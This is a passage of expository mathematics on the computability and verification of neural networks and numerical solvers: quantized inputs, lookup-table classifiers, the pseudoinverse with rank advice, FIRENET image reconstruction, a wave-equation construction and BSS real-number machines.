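A whole number reaches the machine as a finite string of digits. The program can read the entire string, so it can test whether two numbers are equal. The proof for the step function relied on a positive input that is indistinguishable from 0 in the part the program reads. On the grid, 0 and 0.01 are different strings, so the program can tell them apart. A program can separate the touching classes (0,1] and (1,2) by comparing the input with 1.

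A program can also calculate the scores of a whole-number network without error, because sums and products of whole numbers are whole numbers and ReLU keeps them whole. Picking the highest score caused the failure on real-number inputs, but here the program can detect a tie and break it, for instance in favour of the lower class number.

Hardware is more restrictive than this grid. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) defines a fixed-point format by its total number of bits, the number of bits after the point, and rules for rounding and overflow. With eight bits, four after the point, the format covers −8 to 7.9375 in steps of 0.0625. The product 0.0625 × 0.0625 falls between two grid values, so the hardware rounds it. A program can still compute the network's output exactly by following the same rounding rules.

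### A table of right answers

Boche and colleagues prove that every classifier on a bounded set of whole-number inputs is computable (Proposition 4.12 in the preprint and 4.11 in the journal version, where the other results below are also numbered one lower). Such a set is finite, so a program can contain a table of all the inputs with their classes and look up the answer.

The arrangement of the classes doesn't matter. The grid contains only finitely many images between a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog, and the label can change from one image to the next with no input in between. An extra class for unfamiliar images causes no problem either. Even a perfect exit flag exists for every solver, because the flag is itself a function on a finite set.

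The table would be far too large to store. An image of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 grey levels has 256^784 possible versions, about 10^1888, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Most classifiers also have no program much shorter than the table. If M is the number of images, there are 2^M ways to sort them into two classes, but fewer than 2^(M−10) programs shorter than M − 10 bits. So fewer than one classifier in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than a bare list of its labels. The labels people give to photographs are presumably a rare exception, since networks of manageable size predict them well, but the proposition doesn't depend on this.

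The proof also doesn't show how to fill in the table. Let the inputs be the numbers from 1 to 1,000, and put n in class 1 if program number n eventually stops and in class 2 otherwise. One of the 2^1000 possible tables is correct, so this classifier is computable. Finding that table requires working out which programs stop, and some of them may be searching for a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture. No single method can produce the correct table for every size, because such a method would decide the halting set.

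For photographs, somebody has to supply the right labels. Boche and colleagues remark that a large enough dataset can guarantee a correct solver on a finite domain. If any labelling is possible, "large enough" means every image, because the labels of the other images don't determine the label of one that is left out.

### Relearning a network with whole-number weights

By the corresponding theorem for real weights, every training algorithm fails to recover some network, whichever samples it receives. Boche and colleagues prove the opposite for whole-number weights in their Theorem 4.9. For every architecture and number of samples, there is a single algorithm that can recover the function of any network with whole-number weights exactly, on all whole-number inputs, from a set of samples chosen for that network.

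The proof in the paper's Appendix B works by hiding the weights in the data, so this is less like successful learning than it sounds. The seven-parameter network that imitated the step function illustrates the method.

1. Its weights and biases are 1000, 1000, 0, −1, 1, −1 and 0. Write them as a line of text, separated by commas.
2. Replace each character by two digits: 10 to 19 for the digits 0 to 9, 20 for a comma and 21 for a minus sign. This gives a 42-digit whole number that begins 1110101020.
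3. Use this number as the input of the first sample, together with the network's true output there, which is 1.
4. The algorithm decodes the input and returns the weights. It ignores the output and all the other samples.

The algorithm gets no information from how the network behaves. A similar trick made the theorem for real weights fail when the algorithm only had to handle computable numbers, so quantization explains less of the contrast between the two theorems than it seems to.

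A fairer test fixes the inputs before anyone chooses the network, and then whole numbers do not help. The earlier spikes have a whole-number counterpart:

ReLU(x − a + 1) − 2·ReLU(x − a) + ReLU(x − a − 1).

A neural network with whole-number weights can output 1 at a single whole number a and 0 at every other whole number. If the samples don't include a, no algorithm can use them to distinguish this network from one that always outputs 0. For whole-number inputs from 0 to 255, a dataset must contain all 256 inputs to rule out every such network.

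Theorem 4.10, which is closer to ordinary training, gives an algorithm that takes any samples of a whole-number network and returns a network that matches them all exactly. The algorithm tries networks of the given architecture with whole-number weights one by one and stops at the first that fits. Because it can test whole numbers for equality, it needs no tolerance and always returns the same network for the same data. The corresponding search with real data needed a tolerance, and its result could depend on how the data were represented.

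The theorem assumes that the activation function turns whole numbers into whole numbers, as ReLU does. The sigmoid, a smooth function with values between 0 and 1, qualifies only after rounding. The algorithm also assumes that some network fits the samples. If the samples contradict each other, as (0, 0) and (0, 1) do, it searches forever.

Limiting the weights to a finite range removes this last problem. If each of the seven parameters can take 256 values, there are about 7 × 10^16 networks, and a computer testing a billion per second can test them all in a little over two years. It can also compare their losses exactly and return the best fit, which no algorithm can do in general with real weights. But with 1,000 parameters, there are about 10^2408 networks, too many to test one by one.

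Boche and colleagues describe the two theorems as edge cases. Theorem 4.9 covers all test inputs but only specially chosen training data, while Theorem 4.10 covers all training data but no other inputs. Practical training needs something in between, for which they suggest the same remedies as with real numbers, such as restricting the networks considered.

### Inputs of unlimited size

Without a bound on the inputs, the table would be infinite and the task can again be undecidable, as in the earlier example of the halting set. Boche and colleagues consider unbounded domains untypical of practical quantized classification. That is reasonable for images of a fixed size. For text, it depends on whether the description of the task limits length, since without a limit there are infinitely many possible texts.

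They also suspect that Type 1 failure is rarer on whole numbers than on real numbers, but have no formal proof. Only constant classifiers are computable on a connected domain of real numbers, whereas a program can separate even whole numbers from odd ones, or primes from composites. Their suspicion is plausible only as a claim about the tasks people actually set. Almost all classifiers that divide the whole numbers into two classes are uncomputable, because there are uncountably many of them and only countably many programs.

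Questions about a network can become undecidable in the same way. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) examines whether a given transformer encoder, a network that processes sequences such as texts, accepts any input at all. For encoders as theorists usually define them, no program can answer this in every case. For encoders that calculate with a fixed number of bits, the question is decidable but in some settings NEXPTIME-hard, so any program that always answers it correctly must take more than polynomial time in some cases.

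### The cost of verifying a quantized network

For a feedforward network with inputs of a fixed size and format, a program can in principle check any property by running the network on every input. In practice there can be too many inputs to test, even when the property concerns only small changes to one image. Suppose the property is that a given 28 by 28 image keeps its label when each pixel changes by at most one grey level. Each pixel has up to three possible values, so there are up to 3^784 images to test, about 10^374.

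Alsmann and colleagues study how hard such checks are in the worst case. The problem is NP-complete for exact fractions and linear conditions on the inputs and outputs, and they prove that it remains so when the network and its arithmetic use a fixed-width format. The problem is still in NP, since a program can quickly confirm that an input violates the property by running the network once. It also remains NP-hard because the networks that encode logic puzzles need only simple parameters such as 0, 1 and 1/2, which practically every format stores exactly.

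The paper concludes that sound verification of quantized networks is feasible "without any asymptotic overhead" compared with existing tools, which assume exact arithmetic. This is encouraging because we could then verify the network that is actually deployed. But two NP-complete problems can differ greatly in how hard they are to solve in practice. With exact fractions, once we fix which ReLU units are on, fast methods can solve the remaining linear inequalities. On a grid, the inequalities need whole-number solutions, and such problems are NP-complete in general. Rounding after each operation complicates the problem further.

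*Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) suggested that quantization makes verification fundamentally harder. It proved the problem PSPACE-hard, or at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Most researchers believe such problems are harder than NP-complete ones, but nobody has proved it. The conditions to be verified are bit-vector formulas, which can refer to single bits, as in "the last bit of the output is 0".

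Alsmann and colleagues attribute the extra difficulty to these formulas and not to quantization. Their own theorems show that it also depends on how the problem states the number format:

| How the problem supplies the network | Linear conditions | Bit-vector conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Weights already stored in the format | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Exact fractions, with a fixed-point format named separately | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
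| Exact fractions, with any floating-point format named separately | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, exact difficulty open |

When the format is named separately, seven digits can specify numbers a million bits long. An input that violates the property may then be far longer than the description of the problem, so it is no longer a short proof. A network already stored in 8-bit or 16-bit numbers belongs in the first row, where bit-vector conditions do not make the problem harder.

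### When the grid stands for something continuous

All these results treat the task as defined on the grid. If the original task is about real numbers, someone has to convert it first, and Boche and colleagues argue that the impossibility reappears in the conversion. Their Proposition 4.13 compares a function f on the real numbers with its rounded version, which replaces the input x by the nearest whole number and then applies f. They state that if f is not computable, then for every sufficiently small ε no program can determine for all x whether the two values differ by less than ε.

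The rounded version of the step function returns 0 up to x = 1/2 and 1 beyond it, so it disagrees with the original for x above 0 and up to 1/2. A program that reported every disagreement would have to change its answer abruptly at 0, which no program reading approximations of x can do. Rounding to thousandths shrinks the disagreement to x above 0 and up to 0.0005, but the program's answer would still have to change abruptly at 0.

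The proposition needs a correction. Let f be the function that rounds x to the nearest whole number. It is not computable, because it jumps at the midpoints between consecutive whole numbers. But rounding the input before applying f doesn't change the output, so the versions with and without this extra rounding always agree, and a program that always reports agreement is correct. By the results on connected domains, a computable report must be the same for every input. The two versions agree at every whole number, so that report must be "agree". A correct computable report therefore exists exactly when the two versions agree to within ε on all inputs.

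This condition does not depend on whether f is computable. For f(x) = x and ε = 0.1, the program would have to decide whether x lies within 0.1 of a whole number, and no program can do that for every x, even though f is easy to compute. Proposition 4.13 is therefore another case of the border problem and does not show an obstacle specific to rounding uncomputable tasks.

Boche and colleagues also give an informal argument that does use the uncomputability of f. They argue that a program that verified approximations could be used to compute f. This works if the program can check any proposed answer, because one could propose fractions one after another until it confirmed one. It does not work in general if the program can check only the rounded version's answer, because rejecting that answer does not determine the correct value.

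In their paper on the AI Act, Boche and colleagues write that "the act of quantization itself exhibits Type 1 failure". Finding the nearest whole number is indeed impossible for inputs such as 1/2, supplied as approximations, but a program can find a nearby one. It can round the fraction r_2, which is within 1/4 of x, and the result is at most 3/4 away from x. A sensor does something similar when it records a brightness near 127.5 as either 127 or 128. This is harmless unless the two possible images have different correct labels.

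How much quantization helps therefore depends on what the user wants to know. Someone who sorts scanned digits may define the correct label as the one that fits the stored file. The task is then defined on the grid itself, so Type 1 failure disappears and the difficulty is getting the right labels. For a car that must determine whether the road is clear, the file is only evidence about the scene. As with the radar reading, two scenes can produce the same file but require different decisions, so no machine given only the file can be right about both.

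The impossibility results matter most when a program can request more accuracy whenever it needs it, as in solving an equation whose coefficients include π. Rounding to a fixed grid then replaces the task with a different one, and we need to bound the difference between their answers. If the function being computed has slope at most s and the grid points are h apart, rounding the input changes the answer by at most sh/2, so a user can choose a grid fine enough for any tolerance. A classifier has no such bound at the border between its classes, where rounding can change the class however fine the grid is.

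## Narrowing the task or supplying more information about it

One can keep the inputs as real numbers, supplied as approximations, instead of rounding them to a grid. The task can then either allow a smaller set of inputs or give the program one more fact about each input.

The *pseudoinverse* of a number s is 1/s if s is not 0, and 0 if it is. No program can compute it from approximations alone. As with the step function, a solver given the fractions 0, 0, 0, … must answer after reading some number N of them. Those N fractions could also be the start of a sequence representing 2^-M, for any M ≥ N. The pseudoinverse of 2^-M is 2^M, so the solver's error has no upper limit, and the task remains impossible whatever finite error is allowed.

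The task becomes computable if the program is also told whether s is 0. If s is 0, the program prints 0. Otherwise, it reads fractions until they prove that s is further from 0 than some positive number m. It then reads a fraction r that differs from s by at most δ, where δ is no more than m/2. The difference between 1/r and 1/s is at most 2δ/m², so the program can make it as small as the user wants by choosing a small enough δ.

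### Matrices of known rank

A matrix A turns a list of numbers x into another list, Ax. Its *rank* is the largest number of its rows that are independent, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others. A single number is a matrix whose rank is 0 if the number is zero and 1 otherwise, so the extra fact about s was its rank.

Every matrix A has exactly one pseudoinverse, written A†. For a system of equations Ax = b, A†b is the shortest vector x that brings Ax as close as possible to b. Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2022), in *Turing meets Moore-Penrose*, proved that for matrices with at least two rows and two columns, no program can approximate the pseudoinverse to within any finite error. Their proof places the problem of a single number in one corner of the matrix. For example, for the equations x₁ = 1 and s·x₂ = 1, the pseudoinverse gives (1, 1/s) if s ≠ 0 and (1, 0) if s = 0.

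In this example, the smallest possible distance between Ax and b is 1 if s is 0, and 0 otherwise. Boche and colleagues show that no program can compute this distance with an error below 1/4, and the argument for the step function extends this result to any error below 1/2. So no program can determine in general whether a system of equations has a solution.

A well-known procedure nevertheless converges to the pseudoinverse of every matrix. For a number s between −1 and 1, the procedure starts with y = s and repeatedly replaces y by 2y − s·y². If s is 0, y stays at 0. If s is 0.001, y is about 1.02 after 10 steps and 650 after 20, and after 25 steps it agrees with the correct value, 1000, to eleven decimal places. No program can compute from an arbitrary matrix how many steps are enough. For any one matrix with computable entries, some number of steps is enough, and a program with this number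 built in is correct. Boche and colleagues therefore find that a correct program exists for each such matrix but that no program can produce it from the matrix, which is the same situation as in Type 2 failure.

They also prove that the pseudoinverse is computable for matrices of full rank, the highest rank possible for their dimensions. For square matrices, the program computes closer and closer approximations of the determinant until they rule out 0, and then computes the ordinary inverse. This works however close to 0 a nonzero determinant is, although the program may need very accurate approximations.

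Boche and colleagues state that fixing a lower rank does not help, because the approximations of such a matrix can all have a different rank from the matrix itself. They give no proof, and a formula in their appendix shows that it does help. For a real matrix of rank 1, the formula swaps rows and columns, then divides every entry by the sum of the squares of all entries. Suppose A is the 2×2 matrix whose entries are all 1, and the program has so far read the approximation with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1.001).

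- Inverting the approximation as it stands gives entries of about 1000 and −1000.
- Using the formula for rank 1 gives four entries within 0.0002 of 1/4, which is the correct value.

The approximation has rank 2, but the error in the result is still small, because the formula's result changes only slightly when the entries do. For any other known rank, the formula divides only once, by a number that is never 0 for matrices of that rank.

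The same example refutes the paper's Proposition 17, that the pseudoinverse is computable if every entry is either 0 or larger in size than some fixed ε. The matrices with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1 + δ) meet this condition for ε = 1/2 and small δ, yet their pseudoinverse jumps at δ = 0. The pseudoinverse is computable if no singular value lies between 0 and a known bound, because a program can then find the rank, which is the number of nonzero singular values. Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches lists in certain perpendicular directions.

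The result on known rank is older than the paper. Brattka and Ziegler showed in *Computability of Linear Equations* (2002) that a program can compute all solutions of a solvable system of linear equations if it is given the dimension of the solution set, and that in general it cannot do so without the dimension. Their proof shows why the dimension helps, as in the case of Ax = 0 with two unknowns. A program that has only approximations of A can confirm that a given direction contains no solution except 0, but it cannot confirm that a direction does contain one. If the program is also given the fact that the solutions form a line, it can rule out directions until only a narrow wedge remains, and the line must lie in that wedge. Without that fact, the program cannot confirm that the wedge contains any solution except 0.

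### How much advice a problem needs

Ziegler (2008), in *Real Computation with Least Discrete Advice*, measures how much extra information of this kind a problem needs. Ziegler divides the allowed inputs into k groups and gives the program the number of the input's group along with the approximations. The measure is the smallest k for which some program can solve the problem. It is 1 for a computable function and 2 for the pseudoinverse of a number.

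Several of his results concern eigenvectors, the lists that a matrix only stretches or shrinks, and eigenvalues, the factors by which it does so. The upper bounds in the first two rows of this table come from *Computability in linear algebra* (Ziegler and Brattka, 2004), and Ziegler proved that fewer groups are not enough.

| Problem for a matrix with n rows and columns | Advice that is enough | Fewest groups | Groups for n = 1,000 |
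|---|---|---|---|
| Find a solution of Ax = 0 other than 0, if there is one | The rank | n | 1,000 |
| Find a full set of eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix | The number of different eigenvalues | n | 1,000 |
| Find one eigenvector of a symmetric matrix | How often the rarest eigenvalue occurs, to within a factor of 2 | log₂ n, rounded down, plus 1 | 10 |

A counting argument explains why the last row needs so little advice. A program can compute the list of all n eigenvalues, including repeats, but cannot confirm that two of them are equal. The program is given a number k such that the rarest eigenvalue occurs at least k times but fewer than 2k times. It then searches the list for a set of at least k but fewer than 2k eigenvalues that it can confirm are different from all the others. Such a set contains every copy of each value in it. Each value occurs at least k times, so two different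 values would need at least 2k places, and all members of the set must therefore be equal. The size of the set gives the rank that the program needs to find an eigenvector.

Ziegler's measure also applies to Turing's difficulty with binary digits. A program that computes the first n digits of a number from approximations needs only the n-th digit as advice, so two groups are enough. For example, if the approximations stay close to 1/2, the first three digits are 100 or 011, and the third digit shows which. No finite number of groups is enough to compute all the digits at once.

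The advice can be hard to get even when the measure is small. Any classifier with C classes needs at most C groups, since the class itself can serve as the advice. For the step function, for example, the one bit of advice is the answer.

### One scanner, one matrix

In the small reconstruction problem, minimizing |x₁| + |x₂| subject to a·x₁ + x₂ = y, the obstacle was that the solution jumps from (0, y) to (y/a, 0) as a rises past 1. If a is given as an exact fraction, the program can compare it with 1 and use the matching formula. At a = 1 both formulas are correct. The measurement y can still be given as approximations, because neither formula jumps when y changes. Approximations to a would also be enough if they came with a single bit indicating whether a exceeds 1.

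A medical scanner with fixed settings has one matrix, and only the measurements differ between patients. A programmer can therefore build in the right formula, both for the small problem and for larger problems of this form. For a fixed matrix, a standard result on linear programs implies that solutions can be chosen to change continuously with the measurements, and a ReLU network can represent this choice exactly. The impossibility theorems apply to programs that must handle a whole class of matrices, so they do not rule out a correct solver for this scanner.

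To find that solver, someone still has to settle comparisons such as the one between a and 1. In magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), the usual model matrix contains sines and cosines of simple angles. Colbrook and colleagues supply these numbers as approximations because most are not fractions. But the numbers are roots of polynomials with whole-number coefficients, so a program can calculate with them exactly and decide whether two are equal. The designer can therefore settle the comparisons in principle, and needs to do so only once.

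The stored matrix is only a model of the machine. If the program uses a = 0.9999 and the true value is 1.0001, it prints (0, y) when the correct solution is almost (y, 0). A doctor also wants an image of the patient, and the true image may be (y/2, y/2) or any other pair that fits the measurement. A useful guarantee would bound the distance from the output to the actual object, not to the solution of an optimization problem.

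### FIRENETs

*Fast iterative restarted networks* (FIRENETs) have a guarantee of this kind. *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?* gives an algorithm that constructs them when the object meets one condition and the matrix meets another.

The object must be close to *sparse*, meaning that most of its entries are 0. Photographs and medical images are nearly sparse when written as sums of wavelets (small patterns of different sizes), but not when written as lists of pixels. The theorem groups the wavelets by size into levels and limits the number of non-zero entries in each level.

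The condition on the matrix concerns its *null space*, the set of lists z with Az = 0. The scanner produces the same measurements for x and x + z, so the null space must not contain the difference between two different sparse objects. A simple form of the *null-space property* for s non-zero entries fixes a number ρ below 1 and requires that, for every z in the null space, the s largest entries have a total size of at most ρ times that of the remaining entries. The version in the theorem also covers noise and levels, which can have different weights.

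The small problem fails this test for every a. Its null space consists of the multiples of (1, −a), and the larger of two entries cannot be smaller than the other. Indeed, (y/a, 0) and (0, y) are both sparse and produce the same measurement.

For three unknowns, the two measurements x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₃ pass the test for s = 1. The null space consists of the multiples of (1, 1, 1), where each entry is half the size of the other two together, so ρ = 1/2. If the object is (5, 0, 0), the measurements are 5 and 0. Every list that fits them has the form (5 + t, t, t), with total size |5 + t| + 2|t|. This is smallest at t = 0, so minimizing the total size recovers the object. Small changes to the matrix change the null space only slightly, and ρ stays below 1, so the solution does not jump.

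A FIRENET imitates an algorithm that minimizes a combination of the weighted total size of the entries of x and the mismatch between Ax and y.

1. Each step of the algorithm multiplies by A to compute the mismatch, multiplies by the transpose of A to find a correction, and moves every entry of x towards 0 by a fixed amount, setting it to 0 if it would change sign. Two ReLU units per entry can do the last part.
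2. Writing out a fixed number of these steps one after another gives the layers of a network. This is called unrolling.
3. After a batch of steps, the algorithm restarts from its current answer with rescaled settings. Under the null-space property, each batch reduces the remaining error by a constant factor, so the number of layers grows only in proportion to the number of correct digits.

The algorithm computes the weights from A, the sparsity limits and the constants in the null-space property, without training on example images. If those constants are unknown, it can try a grid of values in a wider network and keep the result with the lowest objective value.

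The theorem bounds the distance between the network's output and the true object by the sum of four terms. The first is proportional to the measurement error, and the second to the object's distance from the nearest sparse one. The third shrinks exponentially with the number of layers, and the fourth is a small tolerance that the user chooses. This is weaker than error control for all objects, because adding layers doesn't remove the first two terms. If the object is exactly sparse and the measurements are exact, both terms are 0, and the user can choose any accuracy. The theorem limiting networks to K − 1 digits is consistent with this because its constructed classes contain problems without the null-space property.

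Colbrook and colleagues compared FIRENETs with trained networks on images. They searched for small changes to the measurements that would do the most damage to AUTOMAP, a network for MRI reconstruction. These changes badly distorted AUTOMAP's images, while the worst changes that the same method found for a FIRENET had little effect. They also trained a U-net, a common type of image network, on pictures of ellipses. The U-net was quite stable, but when they added a detail unlike anything in its training data, it removed that detail almost entirely, while the FIRENET kept it. A search can miss the most damaging change, so these tests support the theorem on a few images but do not extend it. Colbrook and colleagues regard the best balance between stability and accuracy as an open question.

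### A wave that requires its slopes

A result about waves shows that more information about the same input can also change the verdict. Suppose a wave in three-dimensional space starts at rest and travels at speed 1, and its starting height h(r) depends only on the distance r from a centre. At time t, the disturbances from all points at distance t reach the centre at the same moment, and the height there is h(t) + t·h′(t), where h′ is the slope of h. A ripple can be very low but steep, so knowing the starting heights accurately does not determine the height at the centre accurately.

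In the early 1980s, Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards used this effect to find a wave whose starting heights are computable but whose later heights are not. The following version uses the uncomputable number from earlier, the sum of 2^-n over all programs n that stop.

1. For each program n that stops, let k be the step at which it does so, and add a ripple 2^-n · 2^-k · sin(2^k(r − 1)). Multiply the sum of all ripples by r², which keeps the wave smooth at the centre, and call the result h.
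2. To compute h(r), run the first m programs for m steps each. The ripples that this misses add up to at most 2^-m · r², so h is computable.
3. At r = 1, every ripple has height 0 and slope 2^-n. So h(1) = 0, and h′(1) is the sum of 2^-n over all programs that stop.
4. The height at the centre at time 1 is h(1) + h′(1), which is this uncomputable number.

In their paper on inverse problems, Boche and colleagues list the three-dimensional wave equation among the systems that digital machines cannot simulate in general. That verdict applies when the input supplies only the starting heights. In 2002, Klaus Weihrauch and Ning Zhong proved that a program can compute the later wave if the input also includes approximations of the starting slopes. At the centre, the program only has to add h(t) and t·h′(t).

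A digital machine can then no longer be given the wave in the construction, because supplying its slope at r = 1 would mean approximating an uncomputable number. As with the exact fractions for the step function, the difficulty now falls on whoever supplies the input. The program also returns heights without slopes, so its output cannot serve as the starting data for another run. Weihrauch and Zhong showed that this problem disappears if the error is measured by the wave's energy, which depends on slopes as well as heights. Excluding the wave matters little in physics, because the ripple for a program that stops at step 100 is less than 10^-30 units high, far too small to produce or detect.

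### Generality, guarantees and who can confirm the conditions

Boche and colleagues conclude from their work on algorithmic transparency that a trustworthy solver needs a sufficiently narrow description of the problem, unless users accept a different kind of computer or the lack of a guarantee. Excluding the inputs where the solution jumps matters more than excluding many inputs. For example, the pseudoinverse becomes computable when matrices without full rank are excluded, even though almost all matrices have full rank.

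A stronger guarantee requires restricting s further. No fixed accuracy in s is enough to compute 1/s to within a given error for every nonzero s, just as no fixed accuracy is enough for the step function with 0 excluded. But if s is known to be at least 0.001, knowing it to within 5 × 10^-9 keeps the error in 1/s below 0.01, so 28 fractions are always enough.

The guarantee then depends on whether a real input meets the conditions. A program can confirm from approximations that a matrix has full rank, or rank at least p, but it cannot confirm that the rank is at most p, so that fact must come from other knowledge about the problem. For instance, in a connected circuit of resistors with n junctions, the matrix that turns voltages into currents has rank n − 1 whatever the resistances are, because raising all voltages equally changes no current. The rank is therefore known exactly even though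 the resistances are known only approximately.

If the rank given as advice is too high, the program waits forever for a number to move away from 0, and if the rank is too low, the program stops and prints a wrong answer without warning. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1.001) has rank 2, but if the program is told that the rank is 1, it prints entries near 1/4 instead of entries near 1000 and −1000.

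For FIRENETs, the designer of the scanner is responsible for making sure the matrix meets the condition. Checking this directly is slow, since even 10 non-zero entries out of 100 can occupy about 1.7 × 10^13 different sets of positions. Colbrook and colleagues instead choose the measurements at random in a way that gives the matrix the null-space property with high probability.

A user cannot confirm from the measurements alone that the object meets the condition. In the example with three unknowns, the objects (5, 0, 0) and (6, 1, 1) give the same measurements. A method that looks for sparse objects returns (5, 0, 0), and if the true object is (6, 1, 1), the user cannot detect the mistake from the data. The error bound allows for this mistake because (6, 1, 1) is far from sparse, but the user cannot calculate how far without knowing the object.

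Experience with similar objects can make the condition plausible. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction*, report that commercial scanners use several sparsity-based methods, which perform excellently overall. They also cite specially designed examples in which such a method, applied too strongly, added a tumour-like structure to the image or removed diseased blood vessels from it.

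Wu and colleagues' method, ACID, combines a trained network with a sparsity-based method and repeatedly corrects the image by comparing it with the measurements. To show that the corrections converge, they assume that the error of any well-designed and well-trained network is always smaller than the image it is reconstructing. If the error were never more than half as large as the image, ten rounds of correction would shrink the part of the error that affects the measurements by a factor of more than 1,000. Checking the assumption for a new patient would require the true image.

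## Machines that compute with exact real numbers

A program that reads approximations can never confirm that a number is exactly 0. In 1989, Lenore Blum, Michael Shub and Steve Smale defined a machine without this limit, now called the BSS machine. It stores each real number exactly in a single memory cell, even one with infinitely many digits, such as π. In one step, it can add, subtract, multiply or divide two numbers, or choose its next instruction by testing which is larger or whether they are equal. A program may contain finitely many real constants, and it must stop after finitely many steps.

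In *Inverse Problems are Solvable on Real Number Signal Processing Hardware*, Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2022) asked whether a machine that computes with exact real numbers could reconstruct images from too few measurements for every measurement matrix of a given size, which no digital computer can do.

### Decisions by comparison

A BSS machine computes the step function by checking whether x is greater than 0. It can also choose between two reconstructions with a single comparison. Suppose there is one measurement with the value 1, the unknowns have positive coefficients, and the reconstruction may miss the measurement by some ε below 1. Boche and colleagues show that the total size is then smallest when only unknowns with the largest coefficient are non-zero. In the earlier problem with coefficients a and 1, the machine therefore only has to compare a with 1.

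The pseudoinverse is computable too. The usual method subtracts multiples of rows from each other and checks which entries have become 0, so the machine can compute the rank without advice. A ReLU network takes one comparison per unit, and picking the highest score at the end takes a few more.

BSS machines still cannot compute some classifiers, such as one that separates the irrational numbers between 0 and 1 from the rational ones. Any set whose members a BSS machine can confirm is a countable union of *semialgebraic* sets, each described by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities. On the number line, a semialgebraic set consists of finitely many points and intervals. The irrational numbers between 0 and 1 contain no interval and are uncountable, so they cannot be a countable union of such sets.

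It cannot compute square roots exactly either:

1. On any input x, the machine follows some finite path of calculations and comparisons. Along that path it only adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides, so its output is p(x)/q(x) for two polynomials p and q.
2. There are only countably many finite paths but uncountably many inputs, so some path serves infinitely many inputs.
3. If the outputs on that path are correct, then p(x)² = x·q(x)² for infinitely many x, and the two sides must be the same polynomial.
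4. The left side has even degree and the right side has odd degree, which is a contradiction.

Trigonometric functions and logarithms are also not BSS computable, and neither is the sigmoid, because it contains an exponential. A digital computer can approximate all of these to any accuracy, but it cannot compute the step function, which a BSS machine can. The comparison is slightly unfair, since the BSS machine must give exact answers while the digital computer only has to approximate them. If a small error is acceptable, a BSS machine can find a square root by repeatedly halving an interval.

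### Reconstruction as a polynomial problem

Basis pursuit looks for the x with the smallest total size |x₁| + … + |x_N| among all x for which Ax lies within ε of the measurements y. Boche and colleagues turn this into a problem about polynomials:

1. They square the condition on the distance. The sum of the squared mismatches must be at most ε², which is a polynomial inequality.
2. They write each x_i as w_i − z_i, with w_i and z_i at least 0, and minimize the sum of all the w_i and z_i. At the minimum, one number in each pair is 0, so the sum equals the total size of x.
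3. They apply a known algorithm for minimizing a polynomial over a semialgebraic set.

The algorithm in step 3 goes back to Alfred Tarski, who showed how to remove phrases such as "there is an x" from statements about polynomials. For example, "there is an x with x² + bx + c = 0" becomes b² − 4c ≥ 0, which a BSS machine can check directly.

Their Theorem 5.2 states that a BSS machine can solve basis pursuit for all real matrices of a given size, with ε as a further input. This goes too far if the machine must print the solution exactly. Suppose there are three unknowns, the two measurements are x₁ and b·x₂ for some positive b, both have the value 2, and ε = 1. The only solution has

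x₁ = 2 − b/√(b² + 1).

By the argument for square roots, no BSS machine can print this number for every b. A BSS machine can still approximate it as closely as a user wants by repeatedly halving an interval and using Tarski's method to decide which half contains x₁. With only one measurement, the problem needs no square root, and the theorem holds as stated.

A second method, the lasso, minimizes λ times the total size of x plus the square of the distance between Ax and y, with no fixed limit on that distance. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms. Boche and colleagues prove that a BSS machine can solve this problem as well, and here their claim of an exact answer is correct. For each choice of which entries of the solution are positive, negative or 0, the conditions for a minimum are linear, so the machine can try every choice.

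The square-root lasso uses the distance itself instead of its square. In their work on algorithmic transparency, Boche and colleagues write that they cannot establish solvability for this version, because the machine cannot compute the quantity to be minimized. In basis pursuit, they could avoid the square root by squaring the condition. A similar method works here. We can add an unknown t that is at least 0, require t² to be at least the squared distance, and minimize t plus λ times the total size. All the conditions are then polynomial.

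As in basis pursuit, the remaining obstacle is that the solution itself can contain a square root. For instance, λ|x| + √((x − 2)² + 1) is smallest at x = 2 − λ/√(1 − λ²) for λ between 0 and 0.8. The machine cannot solve either problem in general if it must print exact answers, but it can solve both if it may approximate them. Boche and colleagues suggest adding a square-root module to the machine, which would make both examples exactly computable.

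### Substitutes for complex numbers

Scanner models often use complex numbers. A BSS machine that treats each complex number as a single object cannot determine which of two numbers is larger or extract a number's real part. Boche and colleagues therefore store each number as a pair of real numbers. The size of 3 + 4i is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the total size to be minimized contains a square root for every unknown.

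Their first substitute measures 3 + 4i as 3 + 4 = 7, which requires no square roots. This can change the reconstruction. In the equation x₁ + (0.85 + 0.85i)·x₂ = 1, which must hold exactly, basis pursuit sets x₁ to 0 because the x₂ that then solves the equation has size 0.83, while the alternative, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, has size 1. Under the substitute, the same x₂ measures 1.18, so the machine returns x₁ = 1.

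The second substitute is a polynomial that differs from the true total size by at most γ within a region whose extent depends on a number β. The machine can check in advance whether the solutions of basis pursuit lie in that region. The polynomial contains the constants √1, √2, ..., √k, which the programmer must build in, and a new β or γ requires a new machine. For two unknowns with β = 1 and γ = 0.1, the paper's formula gives a k of about 10^8, though a sharper estimate shows that 1,600 is enough. The machine would not need rebuilding if it replaced the square roots with close fractions, which it can calculate itself.

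Boche and colleagues state that they have no bound on the distance between the substitute's solution and the true one. The small problem with coefficients a and 1 shows why. If a = 1.001 and no mismatch is allowed, the smallest total size is about 0.999, at (0.999, 0), but (0, 1) has total size 1. A substitute with an error of 0.01 may return (0, 1), which is about 1.4 away from the solution. The substitute guarantees only that the total size is within 2γ of the minimum. A digital program can offer a similar guarantee in this problem, because when approximations of a cannot determine whether it exceeds 1, both corners have nearly the smallest size.

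### The same machine with approximate inputs

In the results so far, the BSS machine receives A, y and ε as exact real numbers. Boche et al. report that Bastounis et al. and Colbrook et al. also studied BSS machines that receive only sequences of fractions approaching the true values. These machines fail on the same problems as digital computers.

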